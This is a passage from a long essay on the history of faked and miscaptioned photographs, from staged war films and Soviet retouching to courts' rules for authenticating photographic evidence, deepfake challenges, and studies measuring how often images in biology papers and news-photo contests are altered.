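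The quickest solution was to retitle an existing film. The Biograph company had already filmed the battleships *Iowa* and *Massachusetts*, and showed them as the *Maine* and the *Iowa*. *Commercial Warfare and the Spanish-American War*, a history of the film business in those years, cites a newspaper report that a Chicago audience stood and cheered for fifteen minutes. A competitor filmed the *Maine*'s sister ship and claimed the film showed the *Maine* in Havana before the explosion.

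Albert Smith and Stuart Blackton of New York faked a naval battle on film. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Early History of Faking War on Film* quotes Smith's account. They bought large photographs of warships from street vendors, cut out the ships, and nailed them to strips of wood so that they stood upright in a tray holding an inch of water. They put pinches of gunpowder behind each ship and pulled the ships past the camera on threads. Blackton's wife made smoke with a cigarette, and an office boy added more with a cigar. Poor lenses hid the worst flaws, and the film ran for only two minutes. Smith wrote that seeing excited audiences eased his conscience, so he evidently knew he was deceiving them.

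His confession is excellent evidence of the method, but it seems to name the wrong battle. Smith called the film *The Battle of Santiago Bay*, but the partners' account book lists gunpowder, film and two books on the navy on 19 May, before the fleets fought at Santiago on 3 July. The entry suggests that the film showed the battle of Manila Bay, fought on 1 May.

Edward Amet of Illinois and Sigmund Lubin of Philadelphia advertised staged war films as real footage, so neither could have claimed that he was only illustrating the news. Amet floated 1:70 scale metal model ships in a 24-foot tank and fired their guns electrically. He advertised *Bombardment of Matanzas* as filmed with a new "telescopic lens" that worked at very long range. Lubin sold staged fighting as "Just Received from the Battlefield".

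There is more evidence that the filmmakers tried to fool people than that they succeeded. Smithsonian Magazine repeats a story that the Spanish government bought Amet's film for its military archives, but the story is third-hand and comes from unnamed "film-history books". The war correspondent Frederic Villiers, who believed he had been the only cameraman at the Greco-Turkish War of 1897, recalled a friend praising a film of that war in which a soldier beheads an old man. The film was apparently made by Méliès, who never left Paris. But Villiers had a reputation for embellishing his stories. The film historian Stephen Bottomore thinks that a few people believed Méliès's war films, especially when the showman vouched for them, and that others doubted them.

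### How "fake" became an insult

In the 1880s, American reporters cheerfully used "fake" as a trade term for the small inventions that made a report livelier. The word came from the theatre and the criminal underworld. One trade journal cited by Tucher advised turning a "washed-out blonde" of 23 into a charming brunette of 16. An 1894 handbook allowed reporters to make up inessential details. Reporters also used deadlines as an excuse. If the secretary of state's daughter married less than an hour before the deadline, a reporter had to write about the wedding before it ended.

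By the late 1890s this had become embarrassing, because serious newspapers were promoting themselves as sources of verified facts and reporters wanted to be seen as professionals. Even Joseph Pulitzer's sensational *New York World* put up signs in its newsrooms telling staff to be accurate. The word "fake" passed into general use, and people began to talk of fake butter and fake wills.

Photographers then took up faking, just as reporters were dropping it. At a convention in 1902, a speaker declared "I believe in faking", reportedly to great applause. He meant retouching, which he thought served a higher truth than the camera could. Edward Steichen, one of the leading art photographers of the time, argued in 1903 that every photograph was a fake, because the photographer's choices affect every print.

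News photographers could not take this attitude, because they were a new group around 1900 and needed editors to prefer their pictures to an artist's sketch. Their best argument was that an artist could draw a rhinoceros at home in an armchair, while a photographer had to go and find one. So they praised courage and persistence, told each other to put the subject before artistic effect, and condemned anyone who altered a picture to improve it. Their trade journals exposed one newspaper that had printed a photograph of the wrong city on fire. Another had removed a crowd of onlookers from a picture so that the King of England appeared to be inspecting a machine gun alone. A third had paid a young woman ten dollars to pose as a suicide by hanging by the neck for a few seconds. One journal assured its readers in 1905 that the "better class of papers" did not do such things.

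Tucher concludes that by condemning fakes, news photographers defined their profession as one the public could trust. But she notes that they attacked the most outrageous examples and kept quiet about the small changes to snow and sky that nearly everyone made.

The change also had a practical cause. In the same years, cameras became smaller, shutters faster and lenses better, and picture agencies began to distribute news photographs regularly. One of those agencies belonged to George Grantham Bain, who in 1894 had defended newspaper faking as almost a necessity. Once photographers could get a real picture of a horse race, they had less reason to fake one. The social rules that Habgood-Coote credits probably helped, but honest pictures became much easier to take at the same time, and nobody can now separate the two effects.

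### Composographs and the question of intent

The *New York Evening Graphic*, a tabloid published from 1924 to 1932, specialised in faked pictures of events that no photographer could have attended. It called these pictures composographs.

The first came from the Rhinelander trial of 1925, in which a rich New Yorker tried to annul his marriage, claiming that his wife had concealed her Black ancestry. Her lawyer had her show her skin to the jury in a room closed to cameras. The *Graphic* built a copy of the room and photographed stand-ins there with a bare-backed model. Its artists then pasted the heads of the judge, jury, lawyers and husband over those of the stand-ins, as American Heritage's *The Rhinelander Trial* describes. Appert had used the same method more than fifty years earlier. The assistant art director, Harry Grogin, sometimes merged as many as twenty photographs into one picture.

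The Rhinelander picture reportedly sold an extra 100,000 copies. American Heritage's *What do you do if there's no photographer around* (1982) gives the same number for another composograph, of the film star Rudolph Valentino entering heaven, so the figure may be partly newsroom legend.

Frank Mallen, the *Graphic*'s photo editor, later insisted that the paper had never tried to deceive anyone. The captions used the word "composograph", and no reader can have taken a picture of heaven for a real photograph. Stepno, in *The Evening Graphic's Tabloid Reality*, read the paper on microfilm along with criticism from the time, and found that people objected far more to the nudity than to the pasted heads.

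The same defence can be made for much of Fineman's material. Her exhibition included comic postcards of a single ear of corn filling a railway wagon, and pictures of men carrying their own heads. The New York Review of Books points out that such pictures can't be frauds because they aren't presented as true. Counting them as forgeries makes the past look more dishonest than it was. A sitter who paid to have her wrinkles removed from a portrait wasn't deceived either, although someone she sent it to might have been.

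The defence is weaker for pictures that looked like news. Readers of the *Graphic* knew that nobody could photograph Valentino's arrival in heaven, so they could be sure that the picture was an illustration. They had no such clue with a courtroom scene, and the paper's label for these illustrations was a word it had made up. A picture can mislead people whatever its maker intended, and more easily once someone reprints it without the caption.

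Politicians put the same technique to serious use. In 1950, opponents of Maryland senator Millard Tydings distributed a composite picture in which he appeared to be listening to the Communist leader Earl Browder. Tydings lost his seat. American Heritage attributes his defeat to the picture, though no one can know whether it decided the election. A similar fake appeared during the 2016 presidential primaries, when a website reportedly paid for by Ted Cruz showed his rival Marco Rubio happily shaking hands with Barack Obama.

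### Retouching under Stalin

In the Soviet Union, the forgers worked for the state. After Joseph Stalin had a colleague shot, retouchers in publishers' art departments removed the man from old photographs of the two together. They cut him out with a scalpel or painted over him with an airbrush, a small spray gun that lays down even tones. Open Culture's *Long Before Photoshop, the Soviets Mastered the Art of Erasing People* (2017) describes this retouching as one of the more enjoyable jobs in the department.

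When retouchers removed someone from a photograph, they had to invent whatever he had been blocking. A photograph from April 1937 shows Nikolai Yezhov, who ran the secret police during the worst of the purges, walking beside Stalin along the Moscow-Volga Canal. After Yezhov was executed in 1940, a retoucher replaced him with water. NewseumED's *Photographic Lies in Stalin's Russia* shows both versions. In another photograph, Abel Yenukidze, an official who died in the same purges, partly blocked the man next to him. When retouchers removed Yenukidze, they had to make up the rest of that man's suit, according to a review of the evidence from the Hoover Institution.

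Most of what people know about this comes from the British collector David King, who gathered original and altered versions for years and published them side by side in *The Commissar Vanishes* (1997). He could do so because the censors never found every copy, although they tried to make ordinary people help. Index on Censorship's *The Commissar Vanishes* (2017) describes how frightened citizens defaced pictures in their own books.

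Those citizens cannot have been deceived about the faces they were inking out. The retouching was also often clumsy, and New Zealand Geographic's *Time machine* quotes King wondering whether the authorities wanted readers to notice and be afraid. If so, the altered pictures worked partly as threats. They could deceive only people who had never seen the originals, such as schoolchildren some years later.

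King's collection also shows how much estimates of the frequency of forgery depend on luck. An unaltered print survived for each of his cases, but where the last one was burned, the retouched picture is now the only known version.

### The pyramids and the smoke

By the early 1980s, large publishers could alter photographs on a computer. A scanner turned the picture into a grid of numbers, which an operator then changed. The best-known machines, from a company called Scitex, were very expensive, according to the Museum of Hoaxes' *The Case of the Moving Pyramids*, but they made the work far easier than it had been in a darkroom.

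For its February 1982 cover, *National Geographic* used Gordon Gahan's horizontal photograph of camels in front of the pyramids at Giza. The staff moved two of the pyramids closer together to fit the vertical cover and did not tell readers. Gahan complained when he saw it. According to a 1984 article quoted by the Bronx Documentary Center, the editor, Wilbur Garrett, replied that the change merely established a new point of view, as though the photographer had stood a few feet to one side.

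Garrett's defence was weak, because pyramids hundreds of yards away hardly shift when a photographer takes a step or two. The cover misled nobody about anything important, but it gave readers reason to wonder what else the magazine had altered. National Geographic has since said the outcry was deserved.

In August 2006, during the war between Israel and Hezbollah, the news agency Reuters distributed a picture of Beirut after an Israeli air raid. Adnan Hajj, a Lebanese freelance photographer, had made the smoke thicker and darker with a software tool that copies one patch of a picture onto another. The same curls of smoke repeated up the column, and American bloggers noticed within about a day. Reuters withdrew the picture, then found that Hajj had also altered a photograph of an Israeli fighter jet so that it dropped three flares instead of one. Hajj said he had only been trying to remove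 dust marks. Reuters stopped working with him and took all 920 of his pictures off sale.

The air raid and the smoke were real. Hajj lost his job for making the picture slightly more dramatic, and the agency withdrew hundreds of photographs that may have been genuine. This is the kind of penalty Lopes had in mind.

Fear of software also led people to doubt pictures that were probably genuine. In 2013 the World Press Photo contest gave its main prize to Paul Hansen's photograph of a funeral procession in Gaza. The technology site ExtremeTech announced that he had faked it with Photoshop, then softened the headline to a question, while a writer at *Wired* argued that it was not a fake. Tucher points out that both sides were still using "fake," the news photographers' old insult. Hansen's picture was later shown in an exhibition of notoriously faked or doctored photographs. The contest had firmer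 grounds for complaint in 2015, when it disqualified a fifth of its finalists, mostly for excessive processing.

### Why the prediction of 1985 failed

In 1985 the American magazine *Whole Earth Review* put an altered photograph of a flying saucer on its cover. The headline called digital retouching "the end of photography as evidence of anything". The *New York World* had expressed a similar doubt in 1869, after Mumler's hearing, when it asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?"

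Many people still trusted photographs long after Photoshop became common. In 2011, a writer for Nieman Lab said that news photographs carried an inherent trust, citing pictures of that year's tsunami in Japan, but she also observed that people now used "Photoshopped" in casual conversation. The prediction that editing software would end trust in photographs was wrong. A weaker prediction, that it would reduce trust, might have been right, but nobody seems to have measured the change.

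Its main error was to judge how reliable photographs were by whether anyone could fake them, rather than by how often people did. In the earlier invented example, if easier retouching doubled the share of false claims with a matching picture from 1% to 2%, the probability that a pictured claim is true would fall only from 98% to 96%. Forgers had been able to put a flying saucer into a photograph since the 1850s. Computers made this faster, but few people had wanted to do it.

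The cost of equipment explains only part of the delay. In 1985 the machines belonged mainly to companies with reputations to protect, but Photoshop later put similar tools on home computers without ending trust in photographs.

Retouching software also needed a photograph to start from. A Scitex operator could move a pyramid but not create one from nothing, and a convincing composite still took a good eye and suitable source pictures. Those source pictures could also expose a forgery. Gahan knew what his own photograph looked like, and King had the earlier print, so he could show that Yezhov had been removed from the scene beside the canal. Even Hajj, who had the only original, gave himself away by copying smoke from the same picture.

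## How courts decided when a photograph counts as evidence

The hearing that alarmed the *New York World* in 1869 ended without anyone proving that a photograph was fake. A reporter from the paper had complained to the mayor about William Mumler, who sold spirit photographs from a studio on Broadway. A city marshal, Joseph Tooker, paid for a sitting under a false name. Someone at the studio told him that the faint figure in his picture was his dead father-in-law, but Tooker didn't recognise it. He arrested Mumler for fraud, and a magistrate, Joseph Dowling, held a hearing to decide whether to send the case to a grand jury.

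Photographers testified for the prosecution about how to fake spirit photographs. A photographer could expose a plate twice, hide a glass transparency of the "spirit" in the plate holder, or have an assistant in white step briefly into view behind the sitter. The showman P. T. Barnum brought a portrait of himself with the "ghost" of Abraham Lincoln, which the photographer Abraham Bogardus had faked for him.

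Mumler had witnesses too. Charles Livermore, a banker, swore that he recognised his late wife in Mumler's photographs. William Slee, a photographer from Poughkeepsie, had watched Mumler work and found no trick. John Edmonds, a former judge, testified that he believed a camera could photograph a spirit.

Dowling let Mumler go. He said he believed there had been trickery, but that the prosecution had not proved it. Its experts had explained how somebody could fake a spirit photograph, but they had not shown that Mumler had faked his.

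The *World* took the testimony as proof that photographs, which people had treasured because they thought them incapable of lying, could lie very exactly. The newspaper was not neutral, because it had helped to start the case. Courts continued to accept photographs in growing numbers, and judges had to decide what kind of evidence a photograph was.

### A picture as part of somebody's testimony

The US Supreme Court relied on photographs as early as 1859, in *Luco v. United States*, when photographic copies of seals and signatures helped convince the judges that a land grant was a forgery. Nobody objected to the photographs, according to *Ocular Proof* (Carter, 2010), a history of photographs in British, American and Canadian courts.

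One early objection was that photographs were hearsay. Courts generally refuse hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true, because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. During a fight in the 1860s over Sylvia Ann Howland's will, one side's lawyer attacked the other's photographs as "hearsay of the sun" because no one could establish the conditions in which the photographer had made them. A law-journal writer known only as J.A.J. replied in 1869 that hearsay is unreliable because people repeat things inexactly, whereas a photograph gives the court exactly what the camera recorded.

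Most judges avoided this argument. The legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin argued in *The Image of Truth* (1998) that they did so by comparing photographs to maps and diagrams, which courts already knew how to handle. A witness to a road accident might draw a plan of the junction. The plan proves nothing alone, but she can swear that it is correct and use it to explain what she saw, and the other side can question her about it. If a photograph is like the plan, the evidence is still her testimony. Carter credits this comparison with making photographs seem less novel and protecting the old preference for spoken testimony.

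In England, Justice Willes had already reasoned this way in 1864, at the bigamy trial *R. v. Tolson*, where a photograph helped to identify the accused woman's first husband. Willes told the jury that the photograph was only a visible form of the impression the man had left on the witnesses' minds. In 1881 New York's highest court allowed photographs as "aids" if other testimony showed that they were good likenesses. John Henry Wigmore's early twentieth-century treatise on evidence called a picture "mere waste paper" without a person to support it.

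Carter thinks courts also insisted on a witness because they learned in the 1880s how easily photographs could mislead. That probably helped the rule spread, but Willes had stated the idea two decades earlier without mentioning forgery. American courts heard about tampered photographs in the 1870s, but judges rarely said what this meant for photographs in general. So the main protection against forged pictures seems to have begun largely as a way to fit a new kind of exhibit into old rules.

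A New York judge said in 1871 that a court would have to examine the lens, the angle, the plate, the focus and the photographer's skill before relying on a photograph. Such questions were still useful protection, and would have exposed the wide-angle picture of the wall in the 1886 dispute over daylight.

### The sun as a truthful witness

Some judges had much more faith in the camera. In *Franklin v. State*, decided in 1882, the Supreme Court of Georgia considered a photograph of a murder victim's slashed throat. The victim had been buried, so the jury could not inspect the wound itself. Chief Justice James Jackson approved the photograph and wrote, "We cannot conceive of a more impartial and truthful witness than the sun." He thought a photograph would be more accurate than anyone's memory.

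Jackson was probably right that a photograph could show the length and position of the cut more accurately than most witnesses could remember them. But the jury could not tell from the photograph whose throat it showed, whether anyone had moved the body, or who had held the knife.

*The Similitude of the Wound* (Siegel, 2011) finds that by the end of the century the law officially treated a photograph as an illustration, no stronger than the testimony it accompanied. In practice, lawyers, jurors and many judges often took Jackson's view and treated it as independent proof. This is hard to measure because jurors rarely explain their verdicts, but it is plausible, since a juror who has seen a photograph of a wound is unlikely to give it only the weight of a sketch.

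### Pictures that nobody can vouch for

The comparison with a map works only if somebody saw the scene. X-rays, discovered in 1895, posed this problem early because no witness could testify to how a bone looked inside a living leg. Automatic cameras later made the problem common. In *United States v. Taylor* (1976), robbers had locked everyone in a bank vault before the security camera began taking pictures, so nobody could testify that the photographs matched what had happened.

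The appeals court accepted the photographs anyway. Witnesses had described how the camera was installed and triggered, when the film was removed, who had held it since and how it was developed. This approach, now called the silent witness rule, lets a court treat a picture as evidence in its own right, without an eyewitness, if there is enough reason to trust the process that made it. The 1970 revision of Wigmore's own treatise endorsed the idea.

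The rule gives Jackson some of what he wanted, but people still have to testify, vouching for the equipment and for where the film went instead of for the scene. This fits Habgood-Coote's view that what we learn from photographs depends on a whole practice.

Courts could also admit a photograph without an eyewitness to what it showed. In *People v. Doggett* (1948), a California appeals court upheld convictions for an illegal sexual act that rested on a photograph, although no eyewitness described the act. An expert testified that the picture was not a composite, and other evidence indicated when and where it was taken. This approach was reasonable when composites left joins that an expert could find, but it works poorly for pictures generated entirely by software, which have no joins.

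Digital cameras produce no negative, so experts lost the original they had been able to compare with a print. *Gaining/Losing Perspective on the Law, or Keeping Visual Evidence in Perspective* (Buccafusco, 2004) predicted that judges would generally handle new media by analogy with older ones, as they had with photographs. Judges did extend the old rules to digital pictures, along with any assumptions behind them.

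### What Rule 901 requires

In US federal courts, and in the many states with similar rules, a photograph has to clear several hurdles. It must be relevant, and a judge can exclude it if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value, which is a frequent argument about pictures of wounds. It also needs authentication, meaning evidence that it is what the party offering it says it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs this step and gives examples of how to do it:

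- A witness with knowledge says that the picture is accurate. Mnookin's web page *Photographic Evidence* explains that this can be anyone familiar with the subject, and need not be the photographer.
- The picture's contents and the surrounding circumstances identify it.
- Somebody describes the process or system that made the picture and shows that it gives accurate results. Security footage usually comes in this way.

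To authenticate a photograph, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is authentic. The judge doesn't have to be persuaded. The jury considers any remaining doubts and can give the photograph little or no weight.

A photograph passes Rule 901 if a witness has sworn that it is genuine and a reasonable juror could believe her, even if the judge thinks there is only a 30% chance that it is genuine. The rule makes sense if jurors are good at judging such disputes and forgeries are rare. It also spares people the expense of proving the history of every ordinary photograph, most of which nobody doubts.

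An Iowa case shows how the low threshold works when a defendant raises the possibility of AI. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes the case of a woman who received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Police never found the device that recorded it and could not trace the file's history, but she recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. He argued that the video could be a deepfake, but offered nothing to suggest that anyone had manipulated it. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld his conviction and the decision to admit the video.

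Dowling had reached a similar conclusion about Mumler, although there the doubt helped the defendant. In both cases, evidence that people can make convincing fakes did not establish that someone had made one. Without this rule, anyone could exclude a genuine recording by mentioning AI. But the woman's identification is weaker evidence against forgery than it once would have been. A forger with pictures of her, her room and the tattoo could put all of them into a fake, although the defence gave the court no reason to think that anyone had.

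### Generated and enhanced exhibits

In a California housing case against the property company Cushman & Wakefield, a court caught someone presenting a deepfake video as genuine, apparently for the first time. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed because the fake was bad. Risk & Insurance's *AI-Generated Evidence Reaches Courts, Judges Sound Alarm* describes how she became suspicious of a witness in one exhibit, who spoke in a monotone and had a fuzzy face that kept twitching in the same way. She threw out the case in September 2025.

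Another dispute concerned a real recording that had been enhanced with AI. Joshua Puloka, charged with murder after a 2021 shooting outside a bar near Seattle, said he had acted in self-defence. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that they had sharpened with AI software. An analyst for the prosecution objected that the software had created detail missing from the original. In 2024 the judge excluded the enhanced version because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method. The court could consider whether the alteration was reliable because everyone knew about it, whereas a forger would conceal it.

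The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* describes defence lawyers using "the deepfake defense" to cast doubt on authentic evidence. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge in New York set aside a verdict for the defendant because its lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) cites an Ontario judge who accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage was a deepfake. The council's non-binding guidance tells judges not to accept such claims merely because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss them without consideration.

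Nobody knows how often forged exhibits reach court. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, surveyed federal judges. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 931 replied, 45% of those asked, and 15 of them said a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Some of those accusations may have been false, and the figure leaves out forgeries that nobody questioned. It also leaves out state courts, which hear most family disputes. A Virginia state judge has called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

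### Draft rules for AI evidence

The committee that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence has been working on two proposals. Proposed Rule 707 covers evidence that a party openly presents as AI output, such as a facial recognition match. Rule 702 already requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods and sufficient data. Rule 707 would apply those standards to AI output when no expert testifies, so that a party couldn't avoid them by having a technician print the result.

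The committee published a version of proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments. In May 2026 it revised the text so that a party would ordinarily need an expert, then held it back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Even if the rule took effect, it would do little about forged photographs, because people who offer a forgery don't admit that AI made it.

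The other proposal, a draft Rule 901(c), does address forgery. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out how it would work:

1. A party who says that AI fabricated an exhibit must produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. A bare accusation is not enough.
2. If the party does so, the side offering the exhibit must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

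If the challenger had passed the first step, the judge who saw a 30% chance that a photograph was genuine would then have to exclude it. Passing that step could be difficult. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested eight kinds of evidence that could support a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held it. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear in the exhibit. The rest depend largely on records that the other side or a technology company may control. A defendant who can't get the original file, or can't pay someone to examine it, may have good reason to suspect the photograph but no way to reach the second step.

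The committee decided in May that it did not need to change Rule 901 yet, mainly because so few deepfake disputes had reached the courts. It wanted a finished draft that it could propose quickly if that changed. In October it met in Boston and heard from technical experts, including Shira Anderson of OpenAI, who did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images reliably in future. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The committee's parent body next meets on 5 January 2027.

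### When the witness is wrong or lying

From *Tolson* to Rule 901, courts have rarely accepted a photograph without other evidence to support it. Much of that approach still works when anyone can generate a photograph. A witness to a car crash can say that a picture shows the junction as she saw it, and her testimony is useful however the picture was made. Cross-examination can also expose staging and false captions.

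All of this relies on a witness who is honest and can tell whether a photograph is genuine. Livermore seems to have been sincere when he said he recognised his wife in Mumler's photograph, and so does Slee when he reported finding no trick. Today their testimony might well be enough to authenticate such a picture under Rule 901. According to the notes to the draft Rule 901(c), a person with knowledge of an event "may well think that the item is genuine" when it is a deepfake, so such a witness would not ordinarily be enough at the second step.

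Sending the question to a jury doesn't remove the problem. In a forthcoming article, three legal scholars argue that the federal rules tacitly assume judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough, or can at least recognise when they can't. The article's abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026).

Dishonest witnesses are an older problem. A witness who swears to a forged photograph risks prison for perjury, but only if somebody finds out. In a federal case in Texas, a confidential informant gave the government fabricated recordings that were convincing enough to get someone indicted. Nobody has established whether the informant used AI. The government later dropped the charges without giving a reason on the public docket, and no judge in that case ruled on whether the recordings were authentic. The fabrication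 came out in open court only when another judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. The rules committee learned of it from a judge's reply to the survey.

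## How often published pictures were altered or miscaptioned

Courts hear about a forged photograph only when somebody challenges it. Measuring how common forgery is requires checking every picture in a collection, including the ones nobody suspects. Biologists have done this for images in research papers, and a photography contest has done it for its finalists, but nobody has done it for the whole internet. Researchers who study false pictures online usually start from posts already called misleading, so they can say which tricks are common among those posts, but not how many pictures online are misleading.

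### Repeated images in biology papers

Many biology papers use photographs as data. A common kind is the Western blot, which shows proteins from a sample as dark bands on a pale background. An author who lacks the result they want can fake it by reusing a blot from a different experiment or copying a band from one part of the picture to another.

In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016), Bik, Casadevall and Fang looked for such duplication in 20,621 papers that 40 journals published between 1995 and 2014. They chose papers containing the words "Western blot" and examined all the photographic images in them, including pictures of cells, plants and animals. Bik checked every paper by eye, and her two co-authors reviewed whatever she found suspicious. They counted a paper only if all three agreed that it contained inappropriate duplication,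 and 782 papers, or 3.8%, did.

| Most serious problem in the paper | Papers | Share of all papers checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same picture stands for two different experiments | 230 | 1.1% |
| The second copy is shifted, rotated or flipped | 356 | 1.7% |
| Someone copied, covered or added parts of a picture | 196 | 1.0% |

Only the last row clearly counts as alteration. A picture that appears twice under different labels may be genuine, but at least one of the labels is false. Most of the 782 papers therefore contained something close to a miscaptioned photograph.

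Someone assembling a figure can easily use a picture twice by mistake, but flipping it first takes some effort. Bik and colleagues judged that at least half of the problem papers, about 2% of the whole sample, showed signs of deliberate manipulation. They could not establish any particular author's intent.

The 3.8% is a share of papers, and the share of pictures must be much lower. Suppose each paper had 20 photographs (an invented number) and problems struck them at random. One bad picture in about 500 would then be enough to produce the rate they found:

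1 − (1 − 0.00194)²⁰ ≈ 0.038

Problem papers tend to cluster by author, though. The team also took 559 problem papers and checked 2,425 other papers by their first and last authors, and 11% of those had repeated images too. The average is therefore a poor guide for a reader who knows a laboratory's record.

Repeated images also became more common. The team found none in 194 papers from 1995, and fewer than 2% of papers had them in the years up to 2002. The rate jumped to 3.6% in 2003 and stayed near or above 4% after that. By then editing software was widespread, and scientists were preparing their own figures instead of working with professional photographers. But older figures often had lower resolution, which may have hidden manipulation, so cheating may have increased less than it appears.

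The 3.8% figure covers only one kind of problem. Bik and colleagues ignored two other common alterations, joining separate strips of a blot and painting over a smudge. They also didn't compare papers with one another, and they would have missed a picture that an author had invented without copying anything.

### Journals that check before publishing

The *Journal of Cell Biology* has screened pictures since 2002. That year its managing editor, Mike Rossner, noticed alterations in some images while reformatting an electronic submission. Tompa, writing in *The Scientist*, reports that the journal immediately decided to check every image in accepted manuscripts. Rossner, in *How to Guard Against Image Fraud*, urged other editors to do the same and argued that such screening could have caught part of the fraud by Woo-Suk Hwang, whose stem-cell papers had appeared in *Science*.

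Bik and colleagues found repeated images in only 0.3% of the papers they checked from Rossner's journal, compared with 12.4% at the *International Journal of Oncology*. This suggests that screening works, but the evidence is weak. Rossner's journal contributed no more than 1,070 papers to the sample, so 0.3% is at most three papers. Authors with something to hide may also have sent their work elsewhere.

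Newer figures come from the American Society for Microbiology, whose 15 journals screened accepted manuscripts with Imagetwin for a year from March 2023. The program compares pictures with one another and with a database of published ones. A specialist inspected each match and subtracted one picture from the other in Photoshop, which leaves solid black if they are identical. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) reports image problems in 410 of the 2,627 manuscripts screened, or 16%. Of these, 248 had repeated images, 125 had undisclosed joins, and 37 had uneven enhancement.

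Most authors had innocent explanations, such as a mislabelled folder or a placeholder picture that nobody had replaced. The journals revoked acceptance in six cases, 0.23% of the manuscripts screened, because the authors could not explain the problem or produce the original data.

Chaturvedi and colleagues put the rate of repeated images at 3.9% and conclude that it has not risen since Bik's survey. But they divided the 248 manuscripts by 6,416, which is close to the number the society accepts in a typical year. Among the 2,627 that staff screened, the rate was 9.4%. That figure is fairer to compare with Bik's, since Bik also looked only at papers likely to contain photographs. The higher rate doesn't prove that authors became more careless or dishonest, because software can find repeats that a person would miss. An earlier software search, *Automatic detection of image manipulations in the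 biomedical literature*, found manipulated images in about 6% of papers, and in about 22% of those that used gels, another technique whose results are pictures of bands.

Bik and several colleagues followed up 59 such cases in *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, one of the society's journals. According to *Analysis and correction of inappropriate image duplication*, 41 cases led to corrections and 5 to retractions, and the journal took no action on the other 13. The retractions amounted to about 0.5% of all the papers checked.

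Image problems are far more common in some fields. Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues set out to compare treatments for brain injury after a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. Hundreds of compounds had apparently worked in animals, yet doctors had no effective treatment for patients. This made the team suspicious, so they checked the papers instead. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (2025) reports that 243 of 608 papers (40%) had problems, nearly all involving images. In 133 papers, a picture overlapped with one in a different paper, which Bik's method could not have caught.

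That 40% is a poor guide to biology in general, since the team investigated this field because its results already looked wrong. But it shows that pictures in one field can be very unreliable even when the overall average is low. Readers also couldn't have relied on official corrections to warn them, since journals had retracted only 19 of the 243 papers by July 2025.

### Finalists in a news photography contest

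World Press Photo, a foundation in Amsterdam, runs an annual contest for news photographers. In 2015, it disqualified a fifth of the finalists. That figure is probably the best-known statistic about altered news photographs, and it is easy to misread.

That year 5,692 photographers entered 97,912 pictures. The organisers asked for original camera files only when an entry reached the second-to-last round, and analysts compared these with the submitted pictures. World Press Photo's *The 2016 Photo Contest* (2016) reports that, of 100 entries the analysts examined, the jury excluded 12 for cloning, the patch-copying that Adnan Hajj had used on his picture of Beirut. It excluded eight more because the photographer had changed the tones or colours so much that people, objects or backgrounds disappeared. Amateur Photographer reported at the time that the organisers had requested files for 92 entries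 and rejected 20, which would be 22%.

An entry could be a single photograph or a story made up of several, so the share of altered pictures was probably lower than the share of rejected entries. Nobody examined the originals of the pictures eliminated earlier.

The contest's managing director, Lars Boering, told TIME that some photographers couldn't resist removing small details to tidy a picture. The organisers did not think anyone had tried to deceive. In the following year's contest, the details that photographers cloned out included marks on skin, spots of reflected light and shadows. Few of these pictures would count as forgeries, because a photograph of a riot is still good evidence of the riot after someone removes a reflection from a window.

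The rejection rate also changed too quickly to measure photographers' honesty. It was 8% in 2014, according to iMediaEthics' *World Press Photo Entries*, and 20% a year later. For the 2016 contest, the organisers published videos showing what they prohibited, and checked 174 entries. Exclusions for cloning fell to 4%, while exclusions for using toning to hide parts of a picture rose from 8% to 13%. World Press Photo thought its juries had become stricter about colour.

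Generative AI has hardly appeared in these checks. World Press Photo's *2024 Technical Report* (2024) states that the contest's organisers requested files for 380 entries and had 141 examined. They excluded 9 for cloning and 29 for toning. Two of the 29 had relied heavily on an AI tool that adds new detail as it removes graininess. Analysts also checked three entries for possible generated images and found none.

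Contest finalists have reason to polish their work, and some told the organisers that they had mistakenly sent in a version prepared for non-journalistic use. But they also knew that someone would ask for the originals, which an ordinary picture desk may never do. It is therefore hard to say whether finalists altered their pictures more or less often than other news photographers did.

In *The State of News Photography* (2015), a survey by Adrian Hadland and colleagues, a quarter of the photographers said they at least sometimes altered the content of their pictures. The survey drew on contest entrants, and World Press Photo admits that nobody knows how many professional news photographers there are, so there is no way to check whether the sample represents them.

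The quarter is a share of photographers, not pictures, and "sometimes" doesn't specify how many pictures each one altered. If those photographers altered one picture in fifty and the rest altered none, 0.5% of all the pictures would be altered. If they altered one in five, it would be 5%. The wording of the question also matters, because it is easier to admit to altering a picture than to falsifying data. Bik and colleagues cite an analysis of 18 surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to modifying, falsifying or fabricating data, but the gap between the two figures doesn't necessarily mean that news photographers are less honest than scientists.

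### False pictures online

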